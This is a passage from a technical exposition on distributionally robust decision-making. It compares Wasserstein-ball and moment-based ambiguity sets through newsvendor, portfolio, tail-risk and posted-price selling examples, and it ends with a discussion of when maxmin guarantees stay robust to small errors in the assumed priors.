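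*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) allows any reference prior, including a normal distribution or a random path through time. The cost must be upper semicontinuous and have a finite expectation under the reference prior. The paper also allows transport costs that are not distances, for example when moving up costs more than moving down. Gao and Kleywegt's independent proof, released a few days later, covers Wasserstein distances of every finite order, again with any reference prior. Blanchet and Murthy remark that this proof seems to assume that closed balls of states are compact, which is true for vectors of numbers but not for paths.

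These results assume an upper semicontinuous cost, which corresponds to a lower semicontinuous payoff, so they don't cover a seller who posts a price. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) states a later version that does. It requires the cost to have a finite expectation under the reference prior, but not to be continuous.

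### Four observations and one event

Suppose a shop has seen demands of 1, 2, 3 and 4, once each, and cannot serve a demand of 5 or more. Such a demand has probability zero in the shop's record. The worst case is the highest probability it can have if the true prior is within 0.5 of the record.

Here h is 1 when demand is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The opponent gains the same amount from each unit of probability he moves to 5, so he starts with the nearest observation below 5.

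| From | To | Probability moved | Contribution to average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

This uses the whole budget and gives the event a probability of 0.375. The dual confirms that no prior in the ball does better. Probability at ξ earns 0 if it stays and 1 − λ(5 − ξ) if it goes to 5, so the ceiling is

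$$\frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac14 \sum_{\xi=1}^{4} \max\big(0,\; 1 - \lambda(5-\xi)\big).$$

At λ = 1/2 this equals 0.25 + ¼ × ½ = 0.375. The penalty for moving probability from 3 to 5 then exactly equals the gain, so the opponent is willing to move half of that observation's probability and leave the other half.

Gao and Kleywegt describe this greedy procedure for general events. They also prove that including or excluding an event's boundary does not change its worst-case probability. For example, the worst-case probability of a demand *above* 5 is also 0.375, although no prior in the ball attains it, because the opponent has to move probability slightly beyond 5.

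Blanchet and Murthy express the procedure as a formula. The opponent moves every state within distance 1/λ of the event into it. If the reference prior is continuous, the worst-case probability is therefore the reference probability of the event enlarged to include those states. For normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the chance of 160 or more is about 2.3 per cent. With a radius of 1, the opponent can move all demand above about 138.4 up to 160, and the chance rises to about 10 per cent. Cantelli's bound, which uses only the mean and the variance, is 20 per cent.

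### Why N observations need at most N + 1 atoms

The plan in the table splits only one observation. In general, a plan that starts from N observations must satisfy N + 1 linear conditions: a probability of 1/N must leave each observation, and the average distance must not exceed r. The argument that reduced a moment problem to m + 1 atoms also applies to pairs of starting and final states, and reduces the plan to at most N + 1 pairs. Every observation needs at least one pair, so at most one observation can be split between two final states.

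Gao and Kleywegt conclude that if a worst prior exists, there is one that splits at most one of the N observations and moves the rest whole. With a thousand observations, the worst prior can therefore be a slightly distorted copy of the data, whereas Scarf's worst demand distribution has two atoms however much data the shop has.

But a worst prior need not exist. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the record is a single observation of 0 and the cost of a demand θ is max(θ − 1, 0). Putting probability 1/k on a demand of rk and leaving the rest at 0 uses the whole budget r, and gives an expected cost of r − 1/k once rk exceeds 1. As k grows, this approaches the worst-case value r, which no prior attains because the cost of a positive demand is always smaller than its distance from 0.

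### When the ball only adds a constant

A cost is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. On the real line, the smallest such L is the steepest slope. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, no prior in the ball can raise the expected cost by more than Lr. If the cost is also convex and the states fill the whole line, or a whole vector space, this limit is exact:

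$$\sup_{W(\pi,\hat\pi)\le r} \mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h] + Lr.$$

This follows from the dual. If λ ≥ L, moving probability never increases h by more than the transport penalty, so the supremum over z is h(ξ). If λ < L, the opponent can move probability in the steepest direction. Because h is convex, its slope does not decrease along the way, so the net gain grows without limit and the supremum is infinite. The minimum is therefore at λ = L. The opponent can get close to this minimum value by moving a tiny probability ε by a distance r/ε.

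A similar formula appears in machine learning. People who fit a model to data often add a penalty, called a *regulariser*, on the size of its coefficients to stop the model from fitting noise. Kuhn and colleagues report that many popular regularisers can be interpreted in terms of robustness, with the penalty corresponding to Lr. Gao and Kleywegt derive such a penalty for costs that are linear in the uncertain quantities.

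For a portfolio with holdings x and uncertain asset returns, the Lipschitz constant of the loss is the Euclidean length of x if the distance between return vectors is Euclidean. The worst-case expected loss is then the reference expected loss plus r times that length. The length is 1 if all the money is in one asset and 0.71 if it is split evenly between two. When the radius r is large enough, the even split therefore has the lower worst-case expected loss, even if one asset has a somewhat higher expected return.

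### The newsvendor's order stays put

The newsvendor has no such choice. Each unit short costs 4 and each unit over costs 1, so the steepest slope of the cost is 4 whatever the order. Let the reference prior be normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. For an order of q,

$$\text{worst-case expected cost} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[4\max(\theta-q,0)+\max(q-\theta,0)\big] + 4r.$$

The last term does not depend on q, so the shop orders about 125.2 units at every radius, just as it would if it fully trusted the normal distribution. Its worst-case cost is about 42 + 4r, which rises from 42 at radius 0 to 62 at radius 5.

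The same thing happens with a reference prior made of observations. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's linear programme, if demand is unrestricted, λ only has to be at least the steepest slope. The shop then orders the 80th percentile of its sales record for every r. If the record is short and contains too many quiet days, this order will be too low, and enlarging the ball will not correct it.

The ordinary order is already the best one for every radius, because the opponent can do no better than make existing shortages worse. To add the extra 20 at a radius of 5, he can raise the top fifth of demands by 25 units each, or raise only a small part of that fifth, with probability 0.0001, by 50,000 units. Neither move changes how often demand exceeds 125.2 units, and that frequency determines the best order.

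The order can change once demand has an upper limit. Suppose it cannot exceed 200. The opponent can still earn 4 per unit of distance by pushing demands that already exceed the order up to 200, so a small ball has the same effect as before. At an order of 125.2, these moves use up an average distance of about 11.6. If r is larger, he must also move demands from below the order, and these earn less because they first remove a surplus. The best order then jumps to about 170 units. (A lower limit of zero would not matter here, because the steep side of the cost is the upper one.)

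### Orders 1, 2 and infinity

Changing the distance measure also changes the decision. For the Wasserstein distance of order p, the dual replaces λr with λr^p and λd with λd^p. With order 2, a move twice as long uses four times as much of the budget, which discourages the opponent from sending a tiny probability very far. In the limiting case of order infinity, no probability may move farther than r. The worst case then moves the probability at each state ξ to the worst state within r of ξ, and finding it doesn't require the multiplier λ.

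For the newsvendor and order 2, consider the two slopes of the cost separately. On the upward slope the opponent maximises 4(z − q) − λ(z − ξ)², so he moves demand up by 2/λ. On the downward slope he moves it down by 1/(2λ). The dual becomes

$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\; \lambda r^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\max\Big(4(\xi-q)+\frac{4}{\lambda},\;\; q-\xi+\frac{1}{4\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

Minimising over q as well puts one fifth of the reference probability on the upward branch. The average squared move is then 0.2 × (2/λ)² + 0.8 × (1/(2λ))² = 1/λ², and setting it equal to r² gives λ = 1/r. The table compares the results, with demand treated as unrestricted.

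| Order of the distance | Best order quantity | Worst-case expected cost | Both at r = 5 | How the opponent moves demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125.2 | 42 + 4r | 125.2 and 62 | Top fifth up by 5r, or a smaller share of it farther |
| 2 | 125.2 + 0.75r | 42 + 2r | 129.0 and 52 | Top fifth up by 2r, the rest down by r/2 |
| Infinity | 125.2 + 0.6r | 42 + 1.6r | 128.2 and 50 | Top fifth up by r, the rest down by r |

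The costs decrease down the table because, for the same r, the order-2 ball lies inside the order-1 ball and contains the order-infinity ball. The order-2 adjustments are those in Scarf's formula, with r in place of the standard deviation. If the reference prior were a point mass at 100 and r were 30, the shop would order 122.5 units at a worst-case cost of 60, which matches Scarf's result.

How fast the cost grows limits which order of Wasserstein distance can be used. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of the cost θ² with a single observation at 0. For any r > 0, the order-1 ball of radius r contains the prior that puts probability r/ρ on ρ and the rest on 0, for every ρ > r. The expected cost under this prior is rρ, which grows without limit as ρ increases. Gao and Kleywegt therefore recommend choosing an order p high enough that the cost grows no faster than the distance to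 the power p.

An order-2 ball keeps expected squares finite. If the reference standard deviation is 30, every prior in the order-2 ball of radius r has a standard deviation of at most 30 + r, while the order-1 ball includes priors with infinite variance. Kharitenko and colleagues state that a worst prior exists if the cost is upper semicontinuous and grows strictly more slowly than the transport cost. The newsvendor's cost meets this condition with order 2 but not with order 1. A worst prior can still exist with order 1. For the normal reference prior, raising the top fifth of demands by 5r gives one.

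A ball can also be too large because it includes distributions that violate known structure, such as independence. Suppose demands on two days are independent draws from the same prior, and the cost is half their squared difference. The expected cost is then the variance of that prior. If the reference prior is a point mass and the order-2 radius is r, the worst case is r². A standard ball around the joint distribution, large enough to cover all these independent pairs, also lets the opponent make demand high on one day exactly when it is low on the other, which doubles the worst case to 2r². Kharitenko and colleagues keep the independence and approximate the harder problem by a sequence of convex ones. They prove that this sequence converges to the right answer for concave costs.

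### Rare events and inflated tail risk

The opponent's freedom to move small probabilities matters most when the shop cares about rare events. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level β is the average of the worst fraction β of outcomes, such as mean demand on the busiest 1 per cent of days. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, studies what happens to such measures as β shrinks and the radius stays fixed. Over a ball of order p around a continuous prior,

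$$\text{worst-case CVaR} = \text{reference CVaR} + \frac{r}{\beta^{1/p}}.$$

The opponent leaves the bulk of the distribution alone and shifts the whole upper tail by r/β^{1/p}. A fraction β moves that far, so the average of the distance to the power p is r^p, exactly what the ball allows. For normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, a radius of 1 gives these values:

| β | Reference CVaR | Worst case, order 1 | Worst case, order 2 |
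|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 280 | 190 |
| 0.1% | 201 | 1,201 | 233 |
| 0.01% | 219 | 10,219 | 319 |

The reference CVaR grows roughly like the square root of log(1/β), but the worst case grows like a power of 1/β. The relative inflation therefore grows without bound as β shrinks for normal and other light-tailed distributions.

The effect is milder for heavy tails. If the probability of exceeding x falls like x to the power −γ, with γ > p, then as β shrinks the reference CVaR grows like β^(−1/γ) and the worst case like β^(−1/p). With γ = 4 and p = 1, making β 10,000 times smaller multiplies the reference value by about 10 and the worst case by about 10,000. One could shrink r along with β so that both grow at the same rate, but Deo points out that the right rate for r depends on the tail, which is uncertain.

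Another common ambiguity set is a ball based on a *φ-divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two priors give to the same state and ignores distances between states. Deo finds that these balls also inflate the worst case. With the χ² divergence, based on squared relative differences, the worst-case CVaR of a normal reference eventually exceeds the reference value by a factor of √2. For a tail with γ = 4, it grows at least about as fast as β^(−1/2) instead of β^(−1/4). With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a power-law reference, the worst case is infinite.

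Ignoring distances can also rank distributions badly. Gao and Kleywegt compare the grey levels of a low-contrast photograph with those of the true image and of a nearly black one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the photograph is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the nearly black one, so any Kullback–Leibler ball around the photograph that includes the true image also includes the nearly black one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the nearly black one, which gives the sensible ranking, with the true image closer.

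*Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) finds a related problem when the total loss is the sum of several risks whose dependence is uncertain. However close the joint distribution must stay to a reference model, there is some tail level at which the worst-case risk is as high as if nothing were known about the dependence.

Deo's proposed correction keeps a divergence ball but changes its centre and its divergence. The centre comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events. The analyst estimates the tail at a moderately rare level, where there are still enough observations, and extrapolates it to the level of interest. The new divergence penalises large probability ratios so heavily that the ball excludes priors with heavier tails than the centre.

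For light tails, the ratio of the worst-case risk to the true risk then tends to 1 as β shrinks. For power-law tails, only the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1, so the two risks can still differ by a sizeable factor. In Deo's tests on simulated data, Danish fire losses and stock-market factors, this set gave much lower worst-case figures than the standard balls without understating the risk. However, its protection depends on the extrapolated tail. If the true tail is heavier than the estimate, the set excludes the true distribution by design, and a Wasserstein ball may then be safer even though it overstates the risk.

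## How do the two kinds of set compare on the same decision?

The newsvendor places similar orders under both kinds of set, 122.5 units with a known mean and variance and 125.2 or slightly more with a ball around a normal distribution. But we cannot tell from these orders which priors the two sets share, or whether the choice of set would also make little difference to a seller who posts a price.

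### A ball is made of moment constraints

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a prior π lies in the order-1 ball of radius r around π̂ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f] + r \quad \text{for every 1-Lipschitz } f.$$

Each of these inequalities restricts the expectation of one continuous function, so each defines a moment set, and the ball is the intersection of infinitely many of these sets. Taking f(θ) = θ and f(θ) = −θ shows that the mean of π is within r of the mean of π̂. Taking f(θ) = max(θ − q, 0) shows that the expected shortage from any order q can rise by at most r. The variance has no such limit, because θ² is not Lipschitz on an unbounded line.

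Usually no finite list of these constraints describes the ball, but a point mass is an exception. If π̂ puts all its probability on a, every transport plan starts from a, so the order-1 distance to π is the average of |θ − a| under π. The order-1 ball is then the moment set with the single constraint that this average is at most r. Similarly, the order-2 ball is the set of priors under which the average of (θ − a)² is at most r².

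The reverse containment fails for a moment set that fixes the mean exactly. Shifting every state up by the radius r turns the prior at the ball's centre into another prior in the ball with a different mean, so no ball with a positive radius fits inside such a set.

### The Gelbrich set

For order 2 there is a tighter container than a band for the mean. Suppose a transport plan turns a reference prior with mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ into a prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the starting state and the final state. Expanding the square gives

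$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[(\theta-\theta')^2\big] = (\mu-\hat\mu)^2 + (\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2 + 2\sigma\hat\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The last term is never negative, so for every prior in the order-2 ball of radius r, the pair (μ, σ) lies in a disc of radius r around (μ̂, σ̂). The *Gelbrich set* contains all priors, of any shape, whose mean and standard deviation lie in this disc. It is a moment set with uncertain moments, like Delage and Ye's.

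The name comes from an inequality for several dimensions that Gelbrich published in 1990. With mean vectors μ and μ̂ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ̂, the order-2 distance is at least G, where

$$G^2 = \|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma + \hat\Sigma - 2\big(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues introduced the ambiguity set for portfolio problems in *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021). Kuhn and colleagues show that it has a computational advantage, because G² is the value of a semidefinite programme, whereas computing the order-2 distance itself can be #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem), even if one of the two priors has only two atoms.

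The correlation ρ equals 1 when the plan only shifts and stretches the reference prior. So for each mean and standard deviation in the disc, the ball contains at least one prior, the shifted and stretched reference. The Gelbrich set contains every prior with that mean and standard deviation, whatever its shape. If the cost is quadratic, the two sets still have the same worst case, because the expectation of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and the variance. For example, if the cost is (θ − 100)², the reference is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and r = 5, both worst cases are 35² = 1,225.

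*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) proves the same equality in several dimensions for quadratic costs when the distance is Euclidean and the reference prior is elliptical, meaning that its density is constant on ellipsoids around the mean, as the normal distribution's is. *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) uses this property of quadratic costs to replace a search over distributions with a search over a mean vector and a covariance matrix.

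The newsvendor's cost is not quadratic, and the extra distributions in the Gelbrich set raise the shop's worst-case cost. Over the order-2 ball around the normal distribution, the shop's best order is 125.2 + 0.75r, with a worst-case cost of 42 + 2r. Over the Gelbrich set with the same centre and radius, Scarf's formula with a standard deviation of 30 + r gives an order of 122.5 + 0.75r and a worst-case cost of 60 + 2r. The worst-case cost is 18 higher at every radius because the Gelbrich set keeps only the normal distribution's mean and standard deviation, not its shape.

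### One fixed price, two opponents

Now consider a seller who must post a single price p, and who knows that the buyer's valuation has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2. A price of 1 or more guarantees nothing. For a lower price, Cantelli's inequality applied to low valuations limits the probability that the buyer refuses to ¼/(¼ + (1 − p)²), and priors in the set come as close to this limit as one likes. The guarantee is therefore

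$$p \cdot \frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-p)^2 + 1/4}.$$

It is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The worst prior puts about half its probability just below 1/2 and the rest at about 3/2.

Suppose instead that the seller's ambiguity set is the order-1 ball of radius 1/4 around a point mass at 1. The opponent moves probability from 1 to just below p. Each unit travels a distance of 1 − p, so he can make the buyer refuse with probability ¼/(1 − p), as long as this is at most 1. The guarantee is

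$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{4(1-p)}\right),$$

which is again highest at p = 1/2 and again equals 1/4. But the worst prior is different. Half the probability is just below 1/2, and the other half stays at 1.

Each set excludes the other's worst prior. The moment set's worst prior, with atoms near 1/2 and 3/2, is at distance 1/2 from the point mass, twice what the ball allows. The ball's worst prior, with atoms near 1/2 and 1, has mean 3/4, which the moment set forbids. The moment opponent must balance every low valuation with a high one to keep the mean at 1. The high valuations don't directly help him, since a buyer who values the good at 3/2 pays the same 1/2 as one who values it at 1, but they use up half of the permitted variance. The ball doesn't fix the mean, so its opponent uses all of the permitted distance to lower valuations.

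The equal guarantees are a coincidence of the numbers. If σ and r are both 1/2, the sets are nested and the guarantees differ:

| Ambiguity set | Best fixed price | Guarantee | Worst prior (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 (probability 0.50) or 1.50 (0.50) |
| Order-1 ball, radius 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 (0.50) or 1 (0.50) |
| Order-2 ball, radius 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.147 | 0.31 (0.53) or 1 (0.47) |
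| Order-1 ball, radius 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.086 | 0.29 (0.71) or 1 (0.29) |

The order-2 ball in the third row contains every prior in the first row's moment set. It also contains priors with lower means, since it only requires (θ − 1)² to average at most 1/4. Low valuations therefore no longer have to be balanced by high ones, which reduces the seller's guarantee by about two fifths. Dropping the fixed mean made no difference to the newsvendor. An order-2 ball of radius 30 around a point mass at 100 gave Scarf's order and Scarf's worst-case cost. The shop loses money both when demand is low and when it is high, so its worst demand distribution averages 100 even when the mean isn't fixed. A seller loses only from low valuations, so a known mean protects her.

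### What random prices add

A seller who can randomise need not accept 1/4. Carrasco, Luz and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions*, solve the problem of a seller who knows the first N moments of the valuation. In the leading case, the mean is μ₁ and the second moment, the expectation of θ², is at most μ₂. Kos and Messner (2015), in *Selling to the mean*, an earlier working paper by two of the same economists, derive the formulas for this case. The seller draws her price from an interval [a, b], whose ends solve

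$$a\left(1 + \ln\frac{b}{a}\right) = \mu_1, \qquad a(2b - a) = \mu_2.$$

The probability that her price is at most x, for x between a and b, is

$$H(x) = \frac{b\ln(x/a) - (x-a)}{b\ln(b/a) - (b-a)}.$$

The density is proportional to b/x − 1, so low prices are the most likely and the density falls to zero at b. Under the worst prior, the valuation is at least x with probability a/x for every x in the interval, which leaves an atom of size a/b at b. Every price x in the interval then earns x × a/x = a on average, so the seller cannot do better than her random price, and her guarantee is a.

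Ball and Kattwinkel plot the case μ₁ = 2/3 and μ₂ = 1. Solving the two equations gives prices from about 0.174 to 2.96, half of them below 0.50. The worst prior assigns a probability of about 5.9 per cent to the single point 2.96. The guarantee is 0.174, almost three times the 0.060 guaranteed by the best fixed price, 0.26.

Why can the opponent not push revenue below a? Under the random price, a buyer with valuation θ between a and b pays on average

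$$v(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta-a) - \tfrac12(\theta^2-a^2)}{b\ln(b/a) - (b-a)}.$$

This is a parabola that peaks at b. Above b, the average payment stays flat while the parabola falls. Below a, the buyer never buys, so the payment is zero while the parabola is negative. The parabola therefore lies on or below the average payment in every state, so it is the kind of lower bound used in the dual problem. Its expectation depends only on the mean and the second moment, and equals a when these are μ₁ and μ₂. A smaller second moment raises it. Carrasco and colleagues show that the same construction works for N moments. The average payment is then a polynomial of degree N, with its negative parts raised to zero and any later declines flattened out.

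The two sets give different guarantees once the seller can randomise the price. For the moment set with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2, the seller randomises over prices from 0.41 to 1.73 and guarantees revenue of 0.410. For the ball of radius 1/4 around the point mass at 1, the opponent keeps all valuations at or below 1, because moving a valuation above 1 uses budget without reducing revenue. The ball then only requires a mean of at least 3/4, and a result of Kos and Messner on bounded valuations gives the guarantee.

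Kos and Messner use the same numbers as an example, a mean of at least 3/4 and valuations of at most 1. Choosing between prices of 1/3 and 1/2 by coin toss raises the guarantee from 1/4 to 25/96, or about 0.26. The optimal random price has a density proportional to 1/x between 0.382 and 1, and guarantees 0.382, compared with 0.410 for the moment set. With the moment set, the seller gains from occasionally charging more than 1 because the opponent must put some valuations there, but with the ball such prices would earn nothing in the worst case.

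### Why a mean alone guarantees no revenue

A seller who knows only the mean cannot guarantee any revenue with a fixed price, and randomising does not help. Suppose the mean is 1. The opponent can choose a valuation of M with probability 1/M and a valuation of 0 otherwise. Revenue is then at most the seller's average price divided by M, and it vanishes as M grows. (Price distributions with an infinite average do not escape this, because the average payment of a buyer with valuation M still grows more slowly than M.)

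The dual gives the same answer. With one known moment, the lower bound on the average payment must be a straight line in the buyer's valuation. The line cannot start above zero, because a buyer with a valuation of zero pays nothing, and it cannot slope upwards, because payments grow too slowly to stay above it. The best lower bound is therefore zero. If the second moment is bounded, the lower bound can be a parabola, which can rise at first and turn down later.

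Kos and Messner conclude that a more precise estimate of the mean does not help such a seller unless she also has an upper bound on the variance or on the valuation itself. For a seller who knows that the mean is 1, knowing that no valuation exceeds 1.73 gives the same guarantee, 0.410, as knowing that the standard deviation is at most 1/2. However, a seller with the cap on valuations should charge high prices more often.

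This also shows that bounds on the mean describe a ball poorly. Every prior in the order-1 ball of radius 1/4 has a mean between 3/4 and 5/4, but the set of all priors with such means guarantees no revenue. The ball guarantees 1/4 even with a fixed price, because it also limits the average distance of the valuation from 1. This limit excludes priors that put nearly all the probability at zero and keep the mean in range with a tiny probability of a valuation of M.

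### Imposing both kinds of restriction

A seller who trusts both descriptions can keep only the priors that satisfy both. Suppose the valuation has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2, and its distribution is within order-1 distance 1/4 of the point mass at 1. To keep the mean at 1, the opponent has to raise some valuations to offset those he lowers, which uses half of the distance he is allowed. The best fixed price rises to about 0.65 and its guarantee to 0.42, compared with 0.25 under either description alone. The worst prior puts 35 per cent of the probability just below 0.65 and most of the rest near 1.19. The gain over the ball alone comes entirely from the mean and not from the standard deviation, because the opponent can supply any missing variance with a tiny probability of an enormous valuation, which adds almost nothing to the distance.

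With an order-2 ball, the variance matters too. *Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (Bernard, Pesenti and Vanduffel, 2020) bounds *distortion risk measures* over the priors that have a known mean and variance and lie in such a ball. These measures average the quantiles of a loss with weights that the analyst chooses. CVaR is one of them, and insurers also use measures whose weights increase smoothly towards the worst outcomes.

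The formula that led to the Gelbrich set shows how the two restrictions divide the work. Its first two terms measure a change in the mean and a change in the spread, and the third measures a change in shape. Fixing the mean and the variance settles the first two. If they equal the reference values, all that remains of the ball is a lower limit on the correlation between the quantiles of the two distributions:

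$$\rho \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

So the moments prevent the opponent from shifting or stretching the reference distribution as a whole, and the ball prevents him from replacing it with a very different shape. For normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the worst-case mean demand on the busiest 1 per cent of days is as follows:

| Radius | Order-2 ball alone | Mean and variance alone | Both |
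|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 398 | 180 |
| 5 | 230 | 398 | 227 |
| 10 | 280 | 398 | 270 |
| 20 | 380 | 398 | 343 |
| 40 | 580 | 398 | 398 |

As the radius grows, the last column goes from the reference value to the moment bound, as Bernard and colleagues find in general. At small radii, knowing the moments lowers the Wasserstein ball's bound only slightly. Beyond a radius of about 36, the ball has no effect, so the reference distribution no longer matters.

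Adding the Wasserstein restriction changes the worst-case distribution. With only the mean and variance known, worst-case demand is 97 on 99 days out of 100 and 398 on the other day. With both restrictions and a radius of 5, the busiest 1 per cent of demand moves up by about 52 units relative to the rest, which keeps its bell shape with a spread about 6 per cent smaller. Bernard and colleagues also bound value-at-risk, a single high quantile of the loss. There too, a small radius replaces the two-point distributions of the pure moment problem with more plausible ones, which they consider an attraction for risk managers.

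Moment sets that limit the spread only from above have the opposite weakness, since they allow the distribution to collapse to a single point. Suppose a shop suffers a loss whenever demand is between 90 and 110, and knows only that the root-mean-square deviation from 100 is at most 30. The worst distribution is a point mass at 100, which makes the loss certain. Gao and Kleywegt point out this problem in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Dependence Structure* (2017), and combine a second-moment bound with a Wasserstein ball. If the reference distribution is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, collapsing it to its mean takes an average move of about 24. An order-1 ball of radius 5 excludes the point mass and limits the probability of a loss to about 73 per cent, compared with 26 per cent under the reference distribution. The moment bound excludes the distributions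 with enormous variance that an order-1 ball admits. With several uncertain quantities, it also restricts how they vary together.

*Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (Singh and Zhang, 2020) adds moment constraints to a Wasserstein ball for the newsvendor, reduces the problem to a finite-dimensional dual and applies it to car sales. For the shop with normal demand and an order-1 ball, knowing the mean lowers the worst-case cost from 42 + 4r to 42 + 2.5r. The opponent then has to lower some demands by as much as he raises others. Raising demand causes shortages, which cost the shop 4 per unit, but lowering it causes leftovers, which cost only 1. The best order is still 125.2 units.

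Two restrictions can also contradict each other. A shop might take its reference distribution from old sales and its mean and variance from a recent survey. Bernard and colleagues show that the combined set is empty if the squared radius is less than (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)². If the survey gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 36 instead of 30, the radius must be at least 6. At exactly 6, the set contains only one prior, the old distribution stretched to the new standard deviation.

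## Why can a guarantee fail just outside its ambiguity set?

Suppose a seller knows only that the buyer's median valuation is λ, meaning that the valuation is at least λ with probability at least one half and at most λ with probability at least one half. If she posts a price of λ, she sells at least half the time, which guarantees her an expected revenue of λ/2. No way of selling guarantees more, because one prior in her set puts half its probability on 0 and half on λ, and the buyer's average valuation under that prior is only λ/2.

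Ball and Kattwinkel use this example to show how easily a guarantee can fail. If the upper half of the probability moves from λ to λ − ε, the median is at most λ − ε, the buyer never pays λ, and revenue is zero. With λ = 10, the guarantee is 5, but the seller earns nothing if the valuations of 10 are really 9.99, and a seller who took her median from a survey cannot rule that out.

### What makes a guarantee robust

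Let v be the payoff function of the seller's decision, and assume that it is bounded. The decision's guarantee over Π is robust if

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[v(\theta)] \;\ge\; \inf_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[v(\theta)]$$

for every sequence of priors π₁, π₂, … that converges weakly to a prior in the closure of Π (the set together with all limits of its priors). A guarantee fails this test when some fixed loss remains however close the priors come to the set. In the median example the loss is λ/2 for every ε, which is the entire guarantee.

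A robust guarantee may still leave little room for error. If the seller charges 9.90 instead of 10, she guarantees 4.95 at every prior with median 10 or 9.95. This guarantee is robust under the definition, but if the median is 9.85, she may again sell nothing. The definition requires some margin but sets no minimum width.

The test would rule nothing out if we measured closeness by total variation distance, because small errors would then hardly matter. It would also rule nothing out in a model that allows only a few separate valuations, say 6 and 10, because that model has no valuation of 5.99. Ball and Kattwinkel think it natural to treat such valuations as points on a continuous scale, where a small error can change the valuations as well as their probabilities.

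Robustness can also be defined in terms of the ambiguity set itself. Two sets of priors are close in *Hausdorff distance* if every prior in each set is near some prior in the other. If Π is compact, a guarantee over Π is robust exactly when sufficiently small changes to Π in this distance cannot make the guarantee jump down.

To see why, suppose a guarantee is not robust, with bad priors arbitrarily close to Π. Adding one of them to Π barely changes the set but lowers the guarantee by a fixed amount. Conversely, suppose a sequence of sets converges to Π while their guarantees stay lower by a fixed amount. We can pick a bad prior from each set and a nearby prior in Π. Because Π is compact, some subsequence of these nearby priors converges to a prior in Π, and the matching bad priors converge to it too.

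In the median example, capping valuations makes the set compact. A price of 10 guarantees 5 if the assumed median is 10 or more, and nothing if the assumed median is slightly lower.

### Which payoff functions are safe

If v is continuous, a small change in the prior, in the weak topology, changes the expected payoff only slightly, so the guarantee is robust over every ambiguity set. This holds for the random price that Carrasco and colleagues derived for a known mean and second moment, because the buyer's average payment rises continuously with his valuation. If v has a jump anywhere, its guarantee is not robust over at least one ambiguity set.

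If v is lower semicontinuous, its guarantee is robust over every closed set, meaning a set that contains the limits of its priors. Robustness can fail if the set is not closed. Suppose the buyer buys only when his valuation exceeds the price, which makes revenue lower semicontinuous. The price is 10, and the ambiguity set consists of the point masses at 10.1, 10.01, 10.001 and so on. The seller earns 10 under each of them, but they converge to the point mass at 10, which is outside the set and under which she earns nothing.

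Ball and Kattwinkel show that when the ambiguity set contains a single prior, the guarantee is robust if and only if the prior gives probability zero to the states where v is not lower semicontinuous. With a posted price, if the buyer buys when their valuation equals the price, the only such state is the price itself, so the guarantee fails only if the prior has an atom there.

A guarantee over a closed set is also robust if every prior in the set passes this test. Ball and Kattwinkel apply this to a seller of several goods who knows the distribution of each good's valuation, but not how the valuations are related. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2017 that posting a separate price for each good is maxmin-optimal here. The guarantee is robust as long as no good's valuation distribution has an atom at that good's price, so posted prices are not always fragile.

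The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A set that contains priors with an atom at the price can still give a robust guarantee if it also contains priors about as bad as those just outside it. *Rich* sets contain such priors.

### Why worst priors with a few atoms cause trouble

In the median example, the worst prior has two atoms and the price equals one of them. Ball and Kattwinkel prove a similar result for every selling problem of a certain kind whose worst prior has finitely many atoms.

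A principal trades with an agent of unknown type θ. Her mechanism gives type θ an allocation q(θ), possibly random, in return for a payment t(θ). An allocation q is worth b(q, θ) to the agent and has a non-negative cost to the principal. The agent can always decline and get zero, and each type must like its own offer at least as much as any other type's.

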